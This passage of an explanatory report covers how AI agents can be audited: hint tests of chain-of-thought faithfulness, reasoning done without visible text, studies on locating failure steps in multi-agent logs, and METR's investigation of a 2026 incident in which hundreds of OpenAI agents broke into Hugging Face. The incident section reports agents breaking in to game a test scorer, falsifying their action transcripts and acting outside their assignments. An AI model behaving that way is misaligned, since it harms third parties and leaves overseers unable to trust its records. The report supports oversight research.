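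These higher rates don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the test for an admission was broader, and the model may have been updated in the meantime. The rate also depends on how answers are classified. When Young used keywords and a panel of three other models on the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

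The test checks only for the hint that the researchers planted, so reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. Some answers may also change to the hinted one for an unrelated reason, in which case the model has no influence from the hint to report.

Users may see even less than these rates suggest, because many products show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. The study counted keywords, so a mention need not be a full admission, but the gap is large enough to matter. A company that keeps the reasoning can investigate influences that users can't see in the answer.

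The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can also do more without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that one model solved maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best earlier model tested. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. It found that models with better basic training in predicting text reason better without writing, and that training by reward can give models more control over what they write.

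### Finding the step where a task went wrong

A log of actions doesn't depend on the agent's honesty in the same way, but it may be thousands of lines long. Suppose three language-model agents run the delivery service. At step 4, the weather agent reads tomorrow's forecast by mistake. At step 9, the planning agent relies on that forecast and chooses the underpass. At step 30, the driving agent gets stuck in the water. Anyone can see the failure at step 30, but finding its cause requires tracing the log back to step 4.

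In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then had language models look for the mistake by examining the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it to narrow down the location.

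The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The decisive step is hard to find because it depends on what would have happened if that step had gone differently. To identify step 4 in the delivery example, an investigator has to work out that the planning agent would have avoided the underpass if it had seen the right forecast, and the log contains no such run.

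Researchers have since tried to fill that gap. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer the cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. This method identified the decisive step in 47.5% of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built systems, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the comparison method.

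*AgenTracer* (2025) replayed failed tasks with one step corrected, inserted faults into successful ones, and trained a small model on the results. The model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%. Giving its diagnoses to other agent systems improved their results by 4.8% to 14.2%, which suggests that diagnoses can help with repair even if they are often wrong.

Stronger models may have raised these scores since 2025. But on the published figures, a company that acted on an automated diagnosis without checking it would often fix the wrong step, so the diagnosis is best treated as a lead for an investigator. A good check is to rerun the task with the supposed mistake corrected, if the company saved enough information to do so.

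### What records revealed about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when about 700 of them attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. Over six days they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

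The records changed the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, described an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their reasoning showed that they were often confident the tasks couldn't be solved, so a legitimate solution was of little use to them, and they looked for a way to pass without one.

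A log of actions alone might not have shown which of these motives the agents had, since an agent could break into the same system for either reason. The right fix depends on the motive. If the agents wanted the solutions, hiding the solutions better might be enough. If they wanted to fool the scorer because their tasks were impossible, the developers also need to remove such tasks and find out why training produced agents that would rather cheat than report the problem.

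METR could compare the agents' reasoning with their behaviour. It sorted the messages by subject and found that, in the days before the attack, the agents had spent most of their joint effort on ways to deceive or tamper with the scoring, which matched the reasoning they wrote. The transcripts also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignments. They joined in because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

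This is an example of reasoning that is useful without being fully faithful. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even if it does not show everything the network computes. The hint tests show that a single agent's stated reason may leave something out. When hundreds of agents give similar reasons in their private reasoning and their messages, and then act accordingly, the evidence that they had that motive is much stronger.

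But the records were not entirely trustworthy. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed more careful ones.

The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. They also did not seem to try to change the reasoning itself, although it was often incriminating. METR is not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents had not learned to hide it from a scorer. If so, companies that start to reward or punish what models write in their reasoning could lose one of their best sources of evidence.

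The length of the transcripts created other uncertainties, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which were often unreliable. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. The investigators first thought a term in the messages meant a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and nobody could tell them why a large group of agents had stopped at the same moment.

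They also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They therefore could not put the model back in the same situation with a task that was possible and see whether it still joined the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies to investigate how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. This inquiry did not cover how those motives arose in training, so it gives a fairly convincing account of what the agents were trying to do, but not of how they became willing to do it.

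### What a usable record contains

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, say people should be able to inspect an agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, policies, tool use and outcomes. They propose one standard record, the "Minimal Explanation Packet", for several purposes, including auditing an agent and checking that it complies with the rules.

Such a record is most useful if investigators can check it against evidence other than the agent's own account. The items below combine this list with Langley and colleagues' requirements and the problems METR encountered, using the delivery robot as the example.

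- **Instructions and permissions.** The hospital can check these against its own copy.
- **Model, software version and settings.** The developer's release records can confirm them. Engineers need them to rerun a decision.
- **What the agent saw and read.** Investigators can check this if separate equipment stores the original data, as a vehicle recorder does. A camera on the bridge could confirm that there was a fence.
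- **Actions and their results, with times.** These are reliable if software that the agent can't alter records them. Other people's logs, such as those of the hospital's doors, provide a further check.
- **Messages and saved memory.** An outside copy proves what an agent wrote or received, but not that it was true.
- **Options considered and results expected.** For an agent with explicit plans, engineers can rerun the planner and see whether it produces the same options. For a language-model agent, the list is the agent's own account, although anyone can compare the expected travel times with the real ones.
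- **Reasons for each choice.** Weather records can confirm that it was raining. To test whether the rain decided the matter, engineers have to rerun the choice many times with dry weather and see whether the robot still takes the road.
- **Changes of plan.** Comparing the saved plan with the log of actions reveals when the robot departed from it. The reason it gives for doing so needs the same test as any other reason.
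- **Outcome.** The clinic can confirm that the medicine arrived at 2:58, without asking the robot.
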